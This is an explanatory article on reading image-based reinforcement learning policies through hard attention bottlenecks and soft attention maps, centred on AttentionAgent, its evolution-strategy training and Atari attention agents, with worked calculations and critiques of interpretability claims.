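# Reading reinforcement learning policies in pixel space when they use only a small part of the image

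## What does it mean to read a policy in pixel space?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. In many experiments the agent sees its surroundings only through images, such as a video game screen or a robot's camera feed. Its policy, the rule that turns what it observes into an action, is then a neural network with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the agent turned left. Reading a policy in pixel space means looking for the reason in the image, by marking the parts the action depends on. Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) argued in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* that such marks make the policy readable for one kind of agent.

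### Agents that learn from images

The agent learns in a loop. It receives an observation, picks an action, and gets back a new observation and a reward, a number that rates the result. An episode is one run of this loop from start to finish, such as one lap or one life, and the score (or return) is the sum of its rewards. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected score. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes the state, which is the full situation, from the observation, which may contain only part of it. A single image usually shows only part of the state. For example, one frame does not show how fast a ball is moving. Many agents therefore take in several frames at once or carry a memory from step to step.

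CarRacing, a simple driving game, illustrates observations, actions and rewards. In the version that Gymnasium's *Car Racing* documents, the observation is a colour picture of the car and track from above, 96 by 96 pixels, or 27,648 numbers. The action is a steering value between full left and full right, plus gas and brake. Every frame subtracts 0.1 points, and every newly visited tile of the track adds 1000/N, where N is the number of tiles, so a car that completes the track in 732 frames scores 1000 − 73.2 = 926.8. If the car strays far off the track, it loses 100 points and the episode ends. The track is different each time. Tang and colleagues count the game as solved when the average score over 100 consecutive test episodes is above 900.

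DoomTakeCover is a first-person environment that runs on the engine of the shooting game Doom. The player stands along one wall of a rectangular room while monsters at the opposite wall throw fireballs. According to ViZDoom's *Default scenarios/environments*, the player can only move left or right, more monsters appear as time passes, and each moment alive earns one point.

Atari games are old console games that researchers use as a standard test for agents. In Breakout, a frequent example, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play and knock bricks out of a wall. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) argue in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* that agents in these games keep meeting nearly identical situations, so a high score may reflect memorised sequences. In their alternative, Procgen, a program generates the levels for 16 small games with 64 by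 64 pixel images. Researchers can train an agent on a few hundred levels and test it on others it has never seen.

DeepMind Lab is a collection of first-person tasks in 3D mazes and rooms, built on the Quake III Arena game engine. ManiSkill3 is a simulator for robot manipulation tasks such as pushing or picking up an object, and its observations can come from simulated cameras.

### Why a convolutional policy is hard to read

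The standard policy for images is a convolutional network. Its first layer slides small filters, grids of learned weights a few pixels wide, across the image and records how well the pixels match each filter at each position. The next layer does the same with the first layer's output, so each of its numbers depends on a larger area of the image. After several such layers, the final layers combine the numbers from all positions to produce the action. The convolutional agent that Tang and colleagues used for comparison in CarRacing has 445,955 parameters.

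This design takes in every part of the image. Training may push the influence of the grass or the speed display close to zero, but we can't tell directly from the weights whether it has. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), an overview of open problems, reported no known general method that both performed well and made a deep reinforcement learning agent's actions transparent. Researchers have made many attempts since then, and Saulières reviews more than 250 papers.

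### The claim of 2020

Tang and colleagues changed the design of the network. Their agent, AttentionAgent, cuts the image into small square patches, ranks them, and passes information about only the highest-ranked few to its controller, the part of the network that outputs the action. They argue that if the controller can use only a small fraction of the image, marking that fraction shows what the agent acts on. They call such policies "directly interpretable in pixel space". Tang and Ha (2020) make a weaker claim at one point in *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a blog post about the same work, where they say the patches offer "a peek into how the agent is making decisions".

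Inattentional blindness motivated Tang and Ha, who took its selectivity as a model for a useful bottleneck. It is the human failure to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while concentrating on something else. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a famous demonstration in which about half the people counting passes in a ball game miss a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. The human bottleneck lets through more than the analogy suggests, however. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) found that people who denied noticing an object could still, as a group, report its colour, shape and location better than chance.

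A small fraction of the image has to be enough for the task. Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, call a policy sparse-dependent when a small subset of the input is enough to compute the next action, even if that subset changes from moment to moment. Their example is a game in which the agent must collect a coin at the far right. Two frames can look very different and still require the same action, because only the area around the agent and the coin's location matter.

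### Selection, use and explanation

"The marked patches show what the agent acts on" is really three claims, and evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

The weakest is that the network selected the marked regions. In AttentionAgent this is true by construction, and anyone can print the list.

A stronger claim is that the controller uses the positions it receives. It may receive ten and let only two affect its output, or it may have learned a back-and-forth movement that hardly depends on any of them. Unselected patches can also affect the action. They never reach AttentionAgent's controller, but every patch takes part in the ranking, so a change in an unmarked corner can alter which patches are selected and therefore what the controller does. The controller also has a memory, so its action can depend on earlier frames as well as on the patches marked in the current one. Finding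 out what the controller uses requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing the game, the image or the network and checking whether the action changes.

The hardest claim to establish is that a person who sees the marks can explain the agent's action or predict the next one. AttentionAgent's controller receives only the coordinates of each selected patch, not its contents. If the marks in DoomTakeCover fall on a fireball, a viewer, who can see the contents, will naturally conclude that the agent has recognised the fireball and is dodging it.

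*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes this problem in similarly built text classifiers, where a selector picks words and a predictor receives only those words. Many researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful account of the decision because the predictor provably had no other input. But the selector could decide the answer itself and encode it in the positions of the words it picks, say by choosing words near the beginning of the text for one answer and near the end for the other. The predictor could then read the answer from the positions without relying on the words at all. The highlighted words would meet the accepted definition of a faithful explanation but still mislead readers. This example is also quite relevant to an image agent whose controller receives only positions.

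A reading in pixel space is best called "faithful" only when the regions it marks are the ones that determine the action. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people, and warns against conflating them. Marks on fireballs and road edges are plausible at first sight. Their faithfulness is harder to establish, because nobody can observe the decision process directly and every test is a proxy that rests on its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem.

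Researchers do conflate these claims. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents based on heatmaps of important pixels. In all 46, researchers took the bright areas to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 came with further or more direct experimental evidence.

The claim about human understanding can be tested with human participants. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) showed participants three consecutive frames of a Pacman game, as screenshots or as heatmaps, and asked them to predict Pacman's next move and give their reasons. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) had 124 participants study an agent in a simple strategy game under four treatments, and compared how well each group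 understood it. Such studies measure whether a picture helps its viewers, but finding out whether the picture is correct still requires a separate intervention on the agent.

### Built into the network, or computed afterwards

Surveys commonly separate intrinsic explanations, where the policy is interpretable by design, from post-hoc explanations, which are generated after training. Saulières gives a policy written as a set of rules as a typical intrinsic case. AttentionAgent is only partly interpretable by design. Its selection step can be inspected, but its controller is an ordinary neural network, as opaque as any other of its size.

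Readings built into the network come in several forms. Hard selection keeps a fixed number of regions, K, and passes only those to the controller, while soft attention weights all regions by importance. *Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) describes hard weights as either 0 or 1, and soft weights as lying between 0 and 1 and adding up to 1. The distinction is older than its use in these agents, since *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015) presented both "hard" and "soft" attention for a network that writes image captions. Hard selection is difficult to train by gradient descent, the method most neural networks use, which follows the effect of very small changes in the network's parameters. Such a change usually leaves the selected regions the same but occasionally swaps one for another, so there is no smooth effect to follow. Soft attention avoids this problem, but its reading is less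 clear because a region with a low weight still contributes something.

A mask multiplies each pixel, or each number in an internal layer, by a value from 0 to 1, and the values need not add up to a fixed total. Horsch and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which one network computes a mask from the whole image, multiplies the image by it, and passes the result to the policy. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes attention applied directly to patches of the input from attention that reweights feature maps, the grids of numbers inside the network. Each position in a feature map combines information from a larger area of the image, so a mark drawn from it is less exact than it looks. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025) proposes a soft attention module for Atari agents that preserves locations better.

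The main readings computed after training are saliency maps, which are heatmaps of how strongly each part of the image affects the network's output. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the method comes from image classification, and researchers typically apply it to a single agent and a few frames, then interpret the result by eye. Saliency maps work on agents of almost any design and do not restrict them, so a dark area is only an estimate that the area had little influence, whereas hard selection guarantees that nothing from an unselected patch reached the controller.

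### Keys, queries and softmax

AttentionAgent and several later agents rank regions of the image by self-attention, a calculation that compares every part of the input with every other part. Each region, or patch, is a list of pixel values, which two learned tables of weights turn into two much shorter lists, the key and the query. The query is roughly like a search term in a filing system, and the key is like the label on a folder. To score a pair of patches, the network multiplies the key of one by the query of the other, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The sum is large when the two lists agree. Scoring one patch against all patches, including itself, gives a row of numbers.

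Softmax turns that row into shares. It raises the constant e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the shares are all positive and sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each additional point multiplies a patch's share relative to the others by 2.72, so a patch that leads another by five points gets a share almost 150 times as large.

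Tang and colleagues interpret the result as a vote in which each patch splits one vote among all the patches. A patch's importance is the total it receives, and hard selection keeps the K patches with the highest totals. Conventional self-attention instead uses the shares as weights to average the contents of all the patches, so in the example the patch with a share of 0.09 still contributes. If its contents are large numbers and those of the leading patch are close to zero, it may even affect the average more than the leading patch does, although it would hardly show in a picture of the weights.

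## How does an agent act on ten small patches?

AttentionAgent cuts each frame into 529 overlapping patches, ranks them by self-attention, and gives its controller only the positions of the top ten. The whole network has 3,667 parameters. Tang and colleagues used the same design for CarRacing and DoomTakeCover.

### Cutting up the image

The agent first resizes the frame to 96 by 96 pixels and divides every colour value by 255, so all values lie between 0 and 1. A window of 7 by 7 pixels then slides over the image in steps of four pixels. It fits 23 times in each direction, because (96 − 7)/4 + 1 is 23.25, which rounds down to 23. That makes 23 × 23 = 529 patches, and adjacent patches overlap by three pixels. Each pixel has a red, green and blue value, so a patch is a list of 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 numbers.

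Self-attention could work on single pixels, but it compares every unit with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of units. The 529 patches make 279,841 pairs, while the image's 9,216 pixels would make almost 85 million.

### The vote

In AttentionAgent each key and each query has only four numbers. If Wk and Wq are the tables of weights that produce them, and X is the table of all patches, with one patch per row, the agent computes

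A = softmax((XWk)(XWq)ᵀ / √147)

The small ᵀ turns the rows of the query table into columns, so that the multiplication pairs every key with every query. Row i of the result shows how patch i splits its vote among all 529 patches. Dividing by √147, about 12.1, keeps the scores from growing so large that one patch takes nearly the whole row. If one patch scores five points higher than another before the division, its share is only 1.5 times as large. Training can still produce lopsided rows by making the weights larger.

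The sum of column j is the importance of patch j. Here is the calculation for an image with only three patches:

| | Share for patch 1 | Share for patch 2 | Share for patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of patch 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Vote of patch 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Vote of patch 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Importance (column sum) | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

With K = 1 the agent keeps patch 2, and with K = 2 it also keeps patch 3. Each patch's total includes its vote for itself, which makes up more than half of the total for patch 3. The totals always add up to the number of patches, so the average importance in the real agent is 1.

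The example also shows how a discarded patch can affect the result. Patch 1 comes last, but it contributes 0.7 to the winner's total. If its pixels change so that its row becomes (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), and we assume for simplicity that the other rows stay the same, the totals become 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6. The agent then keeps patch 3 instead, so the mark moves even though patches 2 and 3 look the same as before.

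This ranking is simpler than most self-attention. Many attention networks add a position code to each patch, but AttentionAgent does not. Its ranking therefore depends only on the pixels, and two identical squares of grass get the same importance wherever they are. The ranking also has no memory. In the web version of their paper, Tang and colleagues describe it as bottom-up attention, without the top-down feedback signal that most neuroscience accounts of attention include. Whatever the controller has stored from earlier frames can influence the next selection only through the action, which changes the next frame.

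### From patches to positions

Ten patches of 49 pixels cover at most 490 of the image's 9,216 pixels, or about 5%, and less when they overlap. For each selected patch, the agent passes the controller only the row and column of the centre, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and none of the pixel values. The controller therefore receives 20 numbers per frame, compared with 27,648 in the resized image.

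The bottleneck is even narrower than you would expect from the 20 numbers, because each centre can only be in one of 529 places. An ordered list of ten centres carries at most about 90 bits, while the image takes up 221,184 bits at the usual eight per colour value.

Tang and colleagues chose to give the controller the patches' positions. They mention two alternatives, a histogram of the patch's colours and the output of convolutional layers centred on the patch, and note that the choice affects how interpretable the agent is. For example, if the convolutional layers took in a large area around each patch, they could pass information about most of the image to the controller, and the ten small white squares would show only a small part of what the action depends on.

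The patches must also come straight from the image for the votes to mark places on it. *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (2021) describes a later CarRacing agent that reuses AttentionAgent's policy network and training settings but puts another attention layer in front, so the voting takes place among that layer's outputs. To visualize what the agent attends to, the researchers used the added layer's attention matrix, taking the patch with the largest value in each of its 1,024 rows.

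AttentionAgent's controller is a 16-unit long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries numbers forward from one frame to the next. Tang and colleagues preferred an LSTM to feeding in several frames at once because the useful length of history varies by task. A final layer turns the 16 outputs into three numbers. In CarRacing these set the steering, gas and brake, and in DoomTakeCover they determine whether the agent moves left, moves right or stands still.

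### How positions can be enough

Tang and colleagues were surprised that the agent could solve the games from positions alone. They attribute this to the ranking and the controller developing together. If the ranking reliably picks one kind of thing, the controller can treat every position it receives as that thing's position, without any information about its colour or shape.

Pinto and Tavares (2025), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, call this an implicit "agreement" between the two parts. They explain that when the selection contains several kinds of object, the controller can still tell them apart if each kind has its own region of the screen, as a status display at the bottom does. It can also use their rank in the list if the order is consistent, for example with grass always first and track second, but the network then has one more thing to learn. Without either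 regularity, the controller cannot tell a fireball from a patch of wall by coordinates alone.

CarRacing suits this arrangement well because the car is always at the same place in the picture, so the position of the road's edge in the picture is also its position relative to the car. If all ten patches lay along the left edge, the controller could estimate the distance to the edge from their average column, and the direction of the bend from how the columns shift between the lower and upper patches. The LSTM could compare these values with those of earlier frames to detect drift. This is only an illustration of how driving by coordinates could work, and the evolved controller's weights do not show whether it does anything similar.

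### Why ordinary training fails

With hard selection, the controller's input doesn't change smoothly with the importance scores, so gradient descent has nothing to follow. In the three-patch example, raising the importance of patch 3 from 1.0 to 1.1 leaves the coordinates unchanged, because patch 2 still ranks higher at 1.6. Once patch 3 overtakes patch 2, the coordinates jump to another part of the image. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2020) make the same point about top-K selection in general in *Differentiable Top-k Operator with Optimal Transport*, because it swaps indices, "whose gradient cannot be computed", and the selected items change discontinuously with the scores. Gradient descent could still adjust AttentionAgent's controller, but the weights that decide where to look would get no gradient.

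Xie and colleagues get around this problem by replacing the selection with a smooth approximation. Cordonnier, Mahendran and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Patch Selection for Image Recognition*, add random noise to the scores, run the selection 500 times and average the results. A patch just below the cutoff is then selected in some of the runs, and raising its score a little makes this happen slightly more often, which gives training a gradient to follow. Early in training, the average blends many patches. The noise shrinks to zero by the end of training, when the gradients for the scores also vanish and the network makes an ordinary hard selection. On photographs of 960 by 1,280 pixels, a network trained this way to recognise speed-limit signs from five patches was right 91.7% of the time, against 63.0% for the same kind of network applied to the full image.

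*Solving the Needle-in-a-Haystack Problem in Mammography Vision-Language Model with Differentiable Subset Sampling* (2026) describes a recent medical system that also combines noise with a softened selection to pick patches from breast X-rays. Evolution is therefore no longer the only practical way to train a hard selection of patches. However, both of these systems pass on the contents of the patches, and blending two image patches still produces an image of sorts. AttentionAgent passes on positions, and blending two positions produces a point between them that may lie on nothing of interest, so the method would not carry over directly.

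### Training by evolution

Tang and colleagues trained the network without gradients, using an evolution strategy that tries out many versions of the network and moves towards the ones that score best. This general approach is called neuroevolution, and it now has a textbook by Sebastian Risi, Tang, Ha and Risto Miikkulainen, announced in *neuroevolution book* (Miikkulainen, 2025).

The particular method is CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, explains it as a loop. The search keeps a current best guess m, which here is a list of 3,667 numbers, one for each parameter. In each round, or generation, it draws new candidates at random around m:

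candidate = m + σ × N(0, C)

N(0, C) is a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution in 3,667 dimensions with covariance matrix C. *Massively parallel CMA-ES with increasing population* (2024) describes the distribution as an ellipsoidal cloud of points, denser near the middle. C determines the cloud's widths and orientation, and the step size σ sets its overall size.

Each generation of AttentionAgent's search has 256 candidates, each a complete agent that plays the game. A candidate's fitness is its average score over 16 episodes in CarRacing or 5 in DoomTakeCover, because a single episode depends too much on luck. The search ranks the candidates and moves m to a weighted average of the better ones, with the most weight on the best. It then stretches C in the directions that led to good candidates. It also increases the step size when successive moves of m point the same way and reduces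 it when they cancel out.

CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the scores. An agent that scores 914 gets the same advantage whether the agent ranked below it scores 906 or 300, as long as the order stays the same. The search doesn't use gradients, so sudden jumps in which patches are selected do not stop it. Hansen lists discontinuities among the difficulties for which people use such methods.

The price is that C has an entry for every pair of parameters. For 3,667 parameters that is 13.4 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle. For the convolutional agent with 445,955 parameters it would be about 199 billion. CMA-ES was practical here because the agent was so small. Pinto and Tavares break down the total as follows:

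| Part of AttentionAgent | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Keys (147 × 4 weights + 4 constants) | 592 |
| Queries (147 × 4 weights + 4 constants) | 592 |
| LSTM with 16 units | 2,432 |
| Output layer (16 × 3 weights + 3 constants) | 51 |
| Total | 3,667 |

The original training run in CarRacing took roughly 8.2 million episodes, based on 4,096 episodes per generation (256 candidates × 16 episodes each) and the 2,000 generations that Pinto and Tavares report. They repeated the experiment with half the population, half the generations and half the episodes per candidate, or an eighth as many episodes in total. The patch-based agent then averaged 889 in CarRacing, just short of the required 900, and 959 in DoomTakeCover.

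Pinto and Tavares also found that attention-bottleneck agents tend to get stuck during evolution. The controller adapts to the patches the attention part currently selects, so changing them usually lowers the score, even if the change could eventually lead to a better strategy. The patches a finished agent selects therefore evolved together with a matching controller, and other regions might have served the task just as well. Fitness counts only the game score, so evolution also does not directly favor patches that make sense to a person.

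### Self-attention as indirect encoding

In most neural networks, training has to find every connection weight, which neuroevolution researchers call direct encoding. With indirect encoding, training finds a small set of numbers or rules that generate a much larger network. The terms come from biology, where an organism's genetic makeup (its genotype) determines its observed traits (its phenotype). HyperNEAT, for example, uses a small network to calculate each weight of a large one from the locations of the two units that the weight connects. Compressed Network Search stores a large table of weights as a few wave patterns, much as the JPEG format stores a photograph.

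Tang and colleagues argue that self-attention belongs in this family. The 1,184 parameters for keys and queries are the genotype, and the attention matrix with its 279,841 entries is the phenotype. The agent calculates this matrix from the image, so it is different for every frame, unlike the weights of an ordinary network. A larger image with more patches of the same size would produce a larger matrix from the same 1,184 parameters.

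This compression limits what the matrix can be. Before softmax, the matrix is the product of a table with four columns and a table with four rows, so every row is a mixture of four patterns. Tang and colleagues see this limit as useful because it gives the agent a built-in tendency that they connect with attending to a small part of the image. Their argument is a good explanation of how so few parameters can rank so many patches. It explains less about why the agent is interpretable, since K = 10 already ensures that the controller receives only ten positions, whatever the matrix looks like.

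### Scores in 2020

Tang and colleagues compared AttentionAgent with four other methods. The best known is the world model of David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, from *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). It compresses each frame into a short list of numbers, predicts how that list will change, and passes both to a small controller. Ha and Schmidhuber also trained the controller with CMA-ES, using a population of 64, but they trained the much larger perception and prediction parts separately. Two other methods, a genetic algorithm and an extension of it called Deep Innovation Protection, evolve all parts of such a world model together. The fourth, proximal policy optimization (PPO), is a popular gradient-based method, used here to train a convolutional network.

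The table gives the results from 2020, as averages over 100 test episodes with standard deviations.

| Agent | Parameters | CarRacing | DoomTakeCover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 3,667 | 914 ± 15 | 1125 ± 589 |
| World model | 4,733,485 | 906 ± 21 | 1092 ± 556 |
| Genetic algorithm | 4,733,485 | 903 ± 73 | no score |
| Deep Innovation Protection | 4,733,485 | no score | 824 ± 492 |
| PPO | 445,955 | 865 ± 159 | no score |
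| Score that counts as solved | | 900 | 750 |

AttentionAgent solved both games by reaching the required scores within 1,000 generations. Tang and colleagues write that it outperformed the existing methods, but the scores only partly support this. The standard error of an average over 100 episodes is a tenth of the standard deviation, so the two leading averages in DoomTakeCover are each uncertain by almost 60 points, and the 33-point difference between them could easily be chance. In CarRacing, the 8-point lead over the world model is small but probably real for the two agents tested. The 11-point lead over the genetic algorithm could be luck, because that agent's scores varied much more. These spreads don't measure how much the results would change if the researchers retrained each agent from scratch.

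Tang and colleagues attribute the large spread in DoomTakeCover to the game itself. Some fireballs approach from outside the agent's field of view, and the agent can run into one of them while dodging another. Episodes last at most 2,100 steps, so a standard deviation of 589 means the agent sometimes died early and sometimes lasted far longer than average.

The PPO comparison is the weakest one. Tang and colleagues report that published solutions to CarRacing were hard to find, so they searched online forums and code collections and found four attempts. Two either relied on heavy hand-made preprocessing that Tang's team could not reproduce or had not really solved the game. The other two used PPO, and the better one became the baseline. Its score of 865 is therefore that of a good hobby solution at the time, and a team that set out to tune PPO for this game might have done better. Tang and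 colleagues also say that PPO performed poorly in DoomTakeCover, but they give no number.

The agent's clearest advantage is its small size. Tang and colleagues claim at least 1,000 times fewer parameters than existing methods. The agent has about 1,290 times fewer than the world model, but only about 120 times fewer than the PPO agent. They also report that the trained agent kept most of its score when they made small changes to how the games looked.

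### What the authors saw in the patches

Tang and colleagues read the policy by drawing the ten selected patches over each frame as white squares, making more important patches more opaque, and watching the agent play. The descriptions below are their interpretation of these pictures.

In CarRacing, most of the squares were on the borders of the road, and they moved to the coming turn before the car had to change direction. They were mainly on the left side, which the authors consider reasonable because the car drives anticlockwise around a closed loop, so most turns are to the left.

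In DoomTakeCover, the squares fell on fireballs and monsters. When the agent was near a corner of the room, they also fell on the wall, and the authors report that the agent then changed the way it dodged instead of getting stuck. The squares also fell on the status panel at the bottom of the screen, especially the player's portrait in its centre. The authors suspect that the controller used the panel as a fixed reference point for estimating the distance to the fireballs, but later work has raised doubts about how much the agent uses the fireball positions at all.

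Tang and Ha add in their blog post that such pictures are useful for analysing and debugging an agent during development. For example, a developer who sees all ten squares on empty grass knows at once that the selection has gone wrong.

Tang and colleagues also checked whether importance goes together with particular contents. They collected the importance values of patches from 20 test episodes and plotted a histogram of the top 5%. Its shape was similar from episode to episode, although the tracks and the monsters differed, and they concluded that the agent behaves consistently. They then looked at sample patches from different parts of the range:

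| Importance | CarRacing | DoomTakeCover |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | red and white markers at turns | fire |
| Around the top 5% mark | border of the road | texture of the walls |
| Near zero | mostly featureless | mostly featureless |

A caption in the web version describes the CarRacing samples slightly differently, with places near the vehicle first, then road shapes, and open green fields last.

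The authors conclude from these samples that the agent has learned "not only *where* but also *what* to attend to". The design partly guarantees this, because the ranking doesn't use patch positions, so importance can depend only on what the patches contain. The more informative result is that the top-ranked patches contain things a human player would also watch, since evolution could have favoured the dashboard or the grass instead.

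However, the histogram also covers many patches whose positions the controller doesn't receive. The controller gets only the top ten of 529 patches, or 1.9%, so a patch near the 5% mark would usually be excluded. The agent therefore discards the positions of most of the ordinary stretches of road border and wall in the middle row of the table. The histogram also cannot show whether the controller uses the positions it receives, because it only links a patch's pixels to the patch's importance.

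## How do soft attention and learned masks narrow what a policy uses?

Where AttentionAgent selects some parts of the image and discards the rest, soft attention and learned masks give each part of the image, or of the network's feature maps, a weight. Gradient descent can therefore train these weights along with the rest of the policy, but an area that looks dark on the map of weights may still affect the action.

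### Queries from memory

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built an Atari agent whose attention depends on what has happened so far in the game. A convolutional network with its own memory first turns each 210-by-160-pixel frame into a 27-by-20 grid of cells. Each cell holds 128 numbers describing its part of the image. Eight are the cell's key, and the other 120 are its value, the content the cell can pass on. The network appends the same 64 numbers to the key and the value to encode the cell's location using wave patterns across the grid.

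The controller is an LSTM. A small network turns the LSTM's state after the previous frame into four queries of 72 numbers each, the same length as the extended keys. The agent compares each query with the keys of all 540 cells, and softmax turns the scores into a map A of weights. The agent then sums the values V of all cells, weighted by the map:

answer = Σ A(i, j) × V(i, j)

Each of the four queries returns an answer of 184 numbers, so the controller gets 736 numbers from them, compared with 100,800 in the frame. It also receives the queries, its previous action and the previous reward. Mott and colleagues call this top-down attention because the controller's memory determines the queries, in contrast to a bottom-up ranking like AttentionAgent's.

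A query can select by content, by location or by both. If its 64 location numbers are close to zero, the map is bright wherever the content matches, and the controller can read the position of the match from the location numbers in the answer. If its eight content numbers are close to zero, the query selects a fixed part of the screen, and the answer contains whatever is there. Mott and colleagues coloured the maps to show whether content or location contributed more. In the racing game Enduro, one map followed the player's car and the score, mainly by content. Another stayed on the area just ahead of the car, mainly by location. A third scanned the horizon using both, then switched to content once it was tracking another car.

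The agent's scores on 57 Atari games were competitive in 2019. In the table, 0% is the score of random play and 100% is the score of a human player.

| Agent | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Soft attention | 407% | 1,649% |
| Convolutional network, no bottleneck | 285% | 1,480% |
| The same with an LSTM | 45% | 1,222% |

These averages don't show how much the results varied between games. In Seaquest, the attention agent scored 547% and the plain convolutional agent scored 9%, but in Chopper Command the attention agent scored 12% and the convolutional agent scored 5,885%.

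Mott and colleagues also trained two agents whose attention did not depend on the controller's memory. One used the same learned queries for every frame, and the other weighted each cell by the size of its key. Over seven games, both had a median score of about 275%, compared with 541% for the top-down agent. They report that performance dropped in six of the seven games, but the final scores in Enduro are practically equal, so the count should be five. In Seaquest, the agent with fixed queries scored 1,436% and the top-down agent scored 28%. The top-down design had reached 547% there in the main experiment, so a single training run is weak evidence about any one game.

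Mott and colleagues read several strategies from the maps. In Ms. Pacman, one map ran along the paths ahead of the player. In Breakout and Space Invaders, attention rested on a spot away from the player, and the agent moved when a ball or bullet crossed it. They call this spot a "trip wire". To check that attended objects influence the actions, they pasted a fish into the Seaquest image at a time and place where none ever appeared in training. The agent moved towards it and fired. The fish survived because it existed only in the image, and the agent turned back and fired again. The pasted pixels affected the actions in this example, but the test doesn't show that the rest of the image had no effect. The researchers caution that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making".

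### How much gets through the dark areas

Even a very lopsided attention map can let a lot of information through, because it has so many dark cells. Suppose one of the 540 cells scores eight points higher than each of the others. Softmax gives that cell 84.7% of the weight and each other cell 0.028%. The other cells look black in a picture of the map because the leading cell is almost 3,000 times brighter, but together they make up 15.3% of the weight.

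Suppose one of the value numbers is 2 in the leading cell and 1 in all the others. The answer is then 0.847 × 2 + 0.153 × 1 = 1.85. If the background changes so that the number becomes 3 in all the dark cells while the scores stay the same, the answer rises to 2.15. The map does not change, but the controller receives about the same answer as if the number in the leading cell had risen from 2 to 2.36. The effect is this large because all the dark cells changed in the same way. If some had gone up and others down, the changes would mostly have cancelled out. This kind of leakage is therefore best at carrying information about the whole scene, such as the background colour.

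Mott and colleagues tested for leakage in trained agents by setting every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero and rescaling the rest to add up to 1. In the example above, this would remove the whole 15.3%. They ran each agent 15 times with the cutoff and 15 times without it:

| Game | Score with the cutoff, relative to the normal score |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
| Ms. Pacman | 89% ± 13% |
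| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |

They conclude that performance did not degrade. The results are also consistent with a loss of 10% or 20% in the first two games, but these agents clearly don't need the low weights for most of their score. This is good evidence for reading the bright cells in these four games, although a different agent with the same design could still rely on the dark ones.

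### Why the marks are blurred or misplaced

The part of the image that can affect a cell, called its receptive field, is usually much larger than the square that represents the cell on the map, so knowing which cells an agent uses doesn't tell us exactly which pixels it uses. In Mott's network, neighbouring cells are 8 pixels apart, so the map shows each cell as a square of about 8 by 8 pixels. The receptive field is 8 pixels wide after the first layer, 20 after the second and 36 after the memory layer, which means each cell draws on an area about 20 times as large as its square. The memory layer also passes information between neighbouring cells at every step, so what a cell holds from ten steps ago may come from almost 100 pixels away. A bright cell on an empty stretch of maze could therefore carry information about a nearby ghost.

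In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) draw each cell's entire receptive field on the image, with brightness proportional to the cell's weight, so the blur is visible in the map. They added soft attention to the standard Atari network and got about the same scores as without it, but the maps were very coarse. A second network with small receptive fields gave sharp maps but mostly lower scores.

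But the lower scores may have little to do with the crispness. The second network fit in the GPU's memory only if it summed the features of all cells before choosing an action. Summing discards the cells' positions, and Nikulin and colleagues did not include location numbers as Mott's team had done. The standard network's scores also fell when they made it sum its cells' features. Each score in the table is the average of five training runs.

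| Game | Large fields | Large fields, cells added up | Small fields, cells added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,634 | 3,356 | 866 |
| Breakout | 624 | 520 | 532 |
| Enduro | 5,094 | 1,917 | 2,114 |
| Ms. Pacman | 5,421 | 4,317 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 2,440 | 1,150 | 1,368 |
| Space Invaders | 9,359 | 1,847 | 1,549 |

When both networks summed over cells, the one with small fields had the higher average score in four of the six games. The scores vary widely, so these small leads mean little, but BeamRider is the only game where small fields seem to have lowered the score by much. Nikulin and colleagues also compared the maps with the eye movements of human players and found no clear winner among the designs, though even a close match would have shown only that a map is plausible.

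*Pay Attention to What and Where?* adds the complaint that attention marks often miss the objects they seem to belong to. To draw a map, researchers usually stretch the small grid of cells to the size of the image. If a window of L pixels moves across an image of width W in steps of S, the grid has (W − L)/S + 1 cells, and stretching spreads them evenly over the whole width, although the centres of the real windows are closer together. For a pixel at position l inside the window of cell m, counting from 0, the horizontal displacement is

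D = mS(1 − 1/r) + l(1 − S/(L × r)), where r = 1 + (S − L)/W

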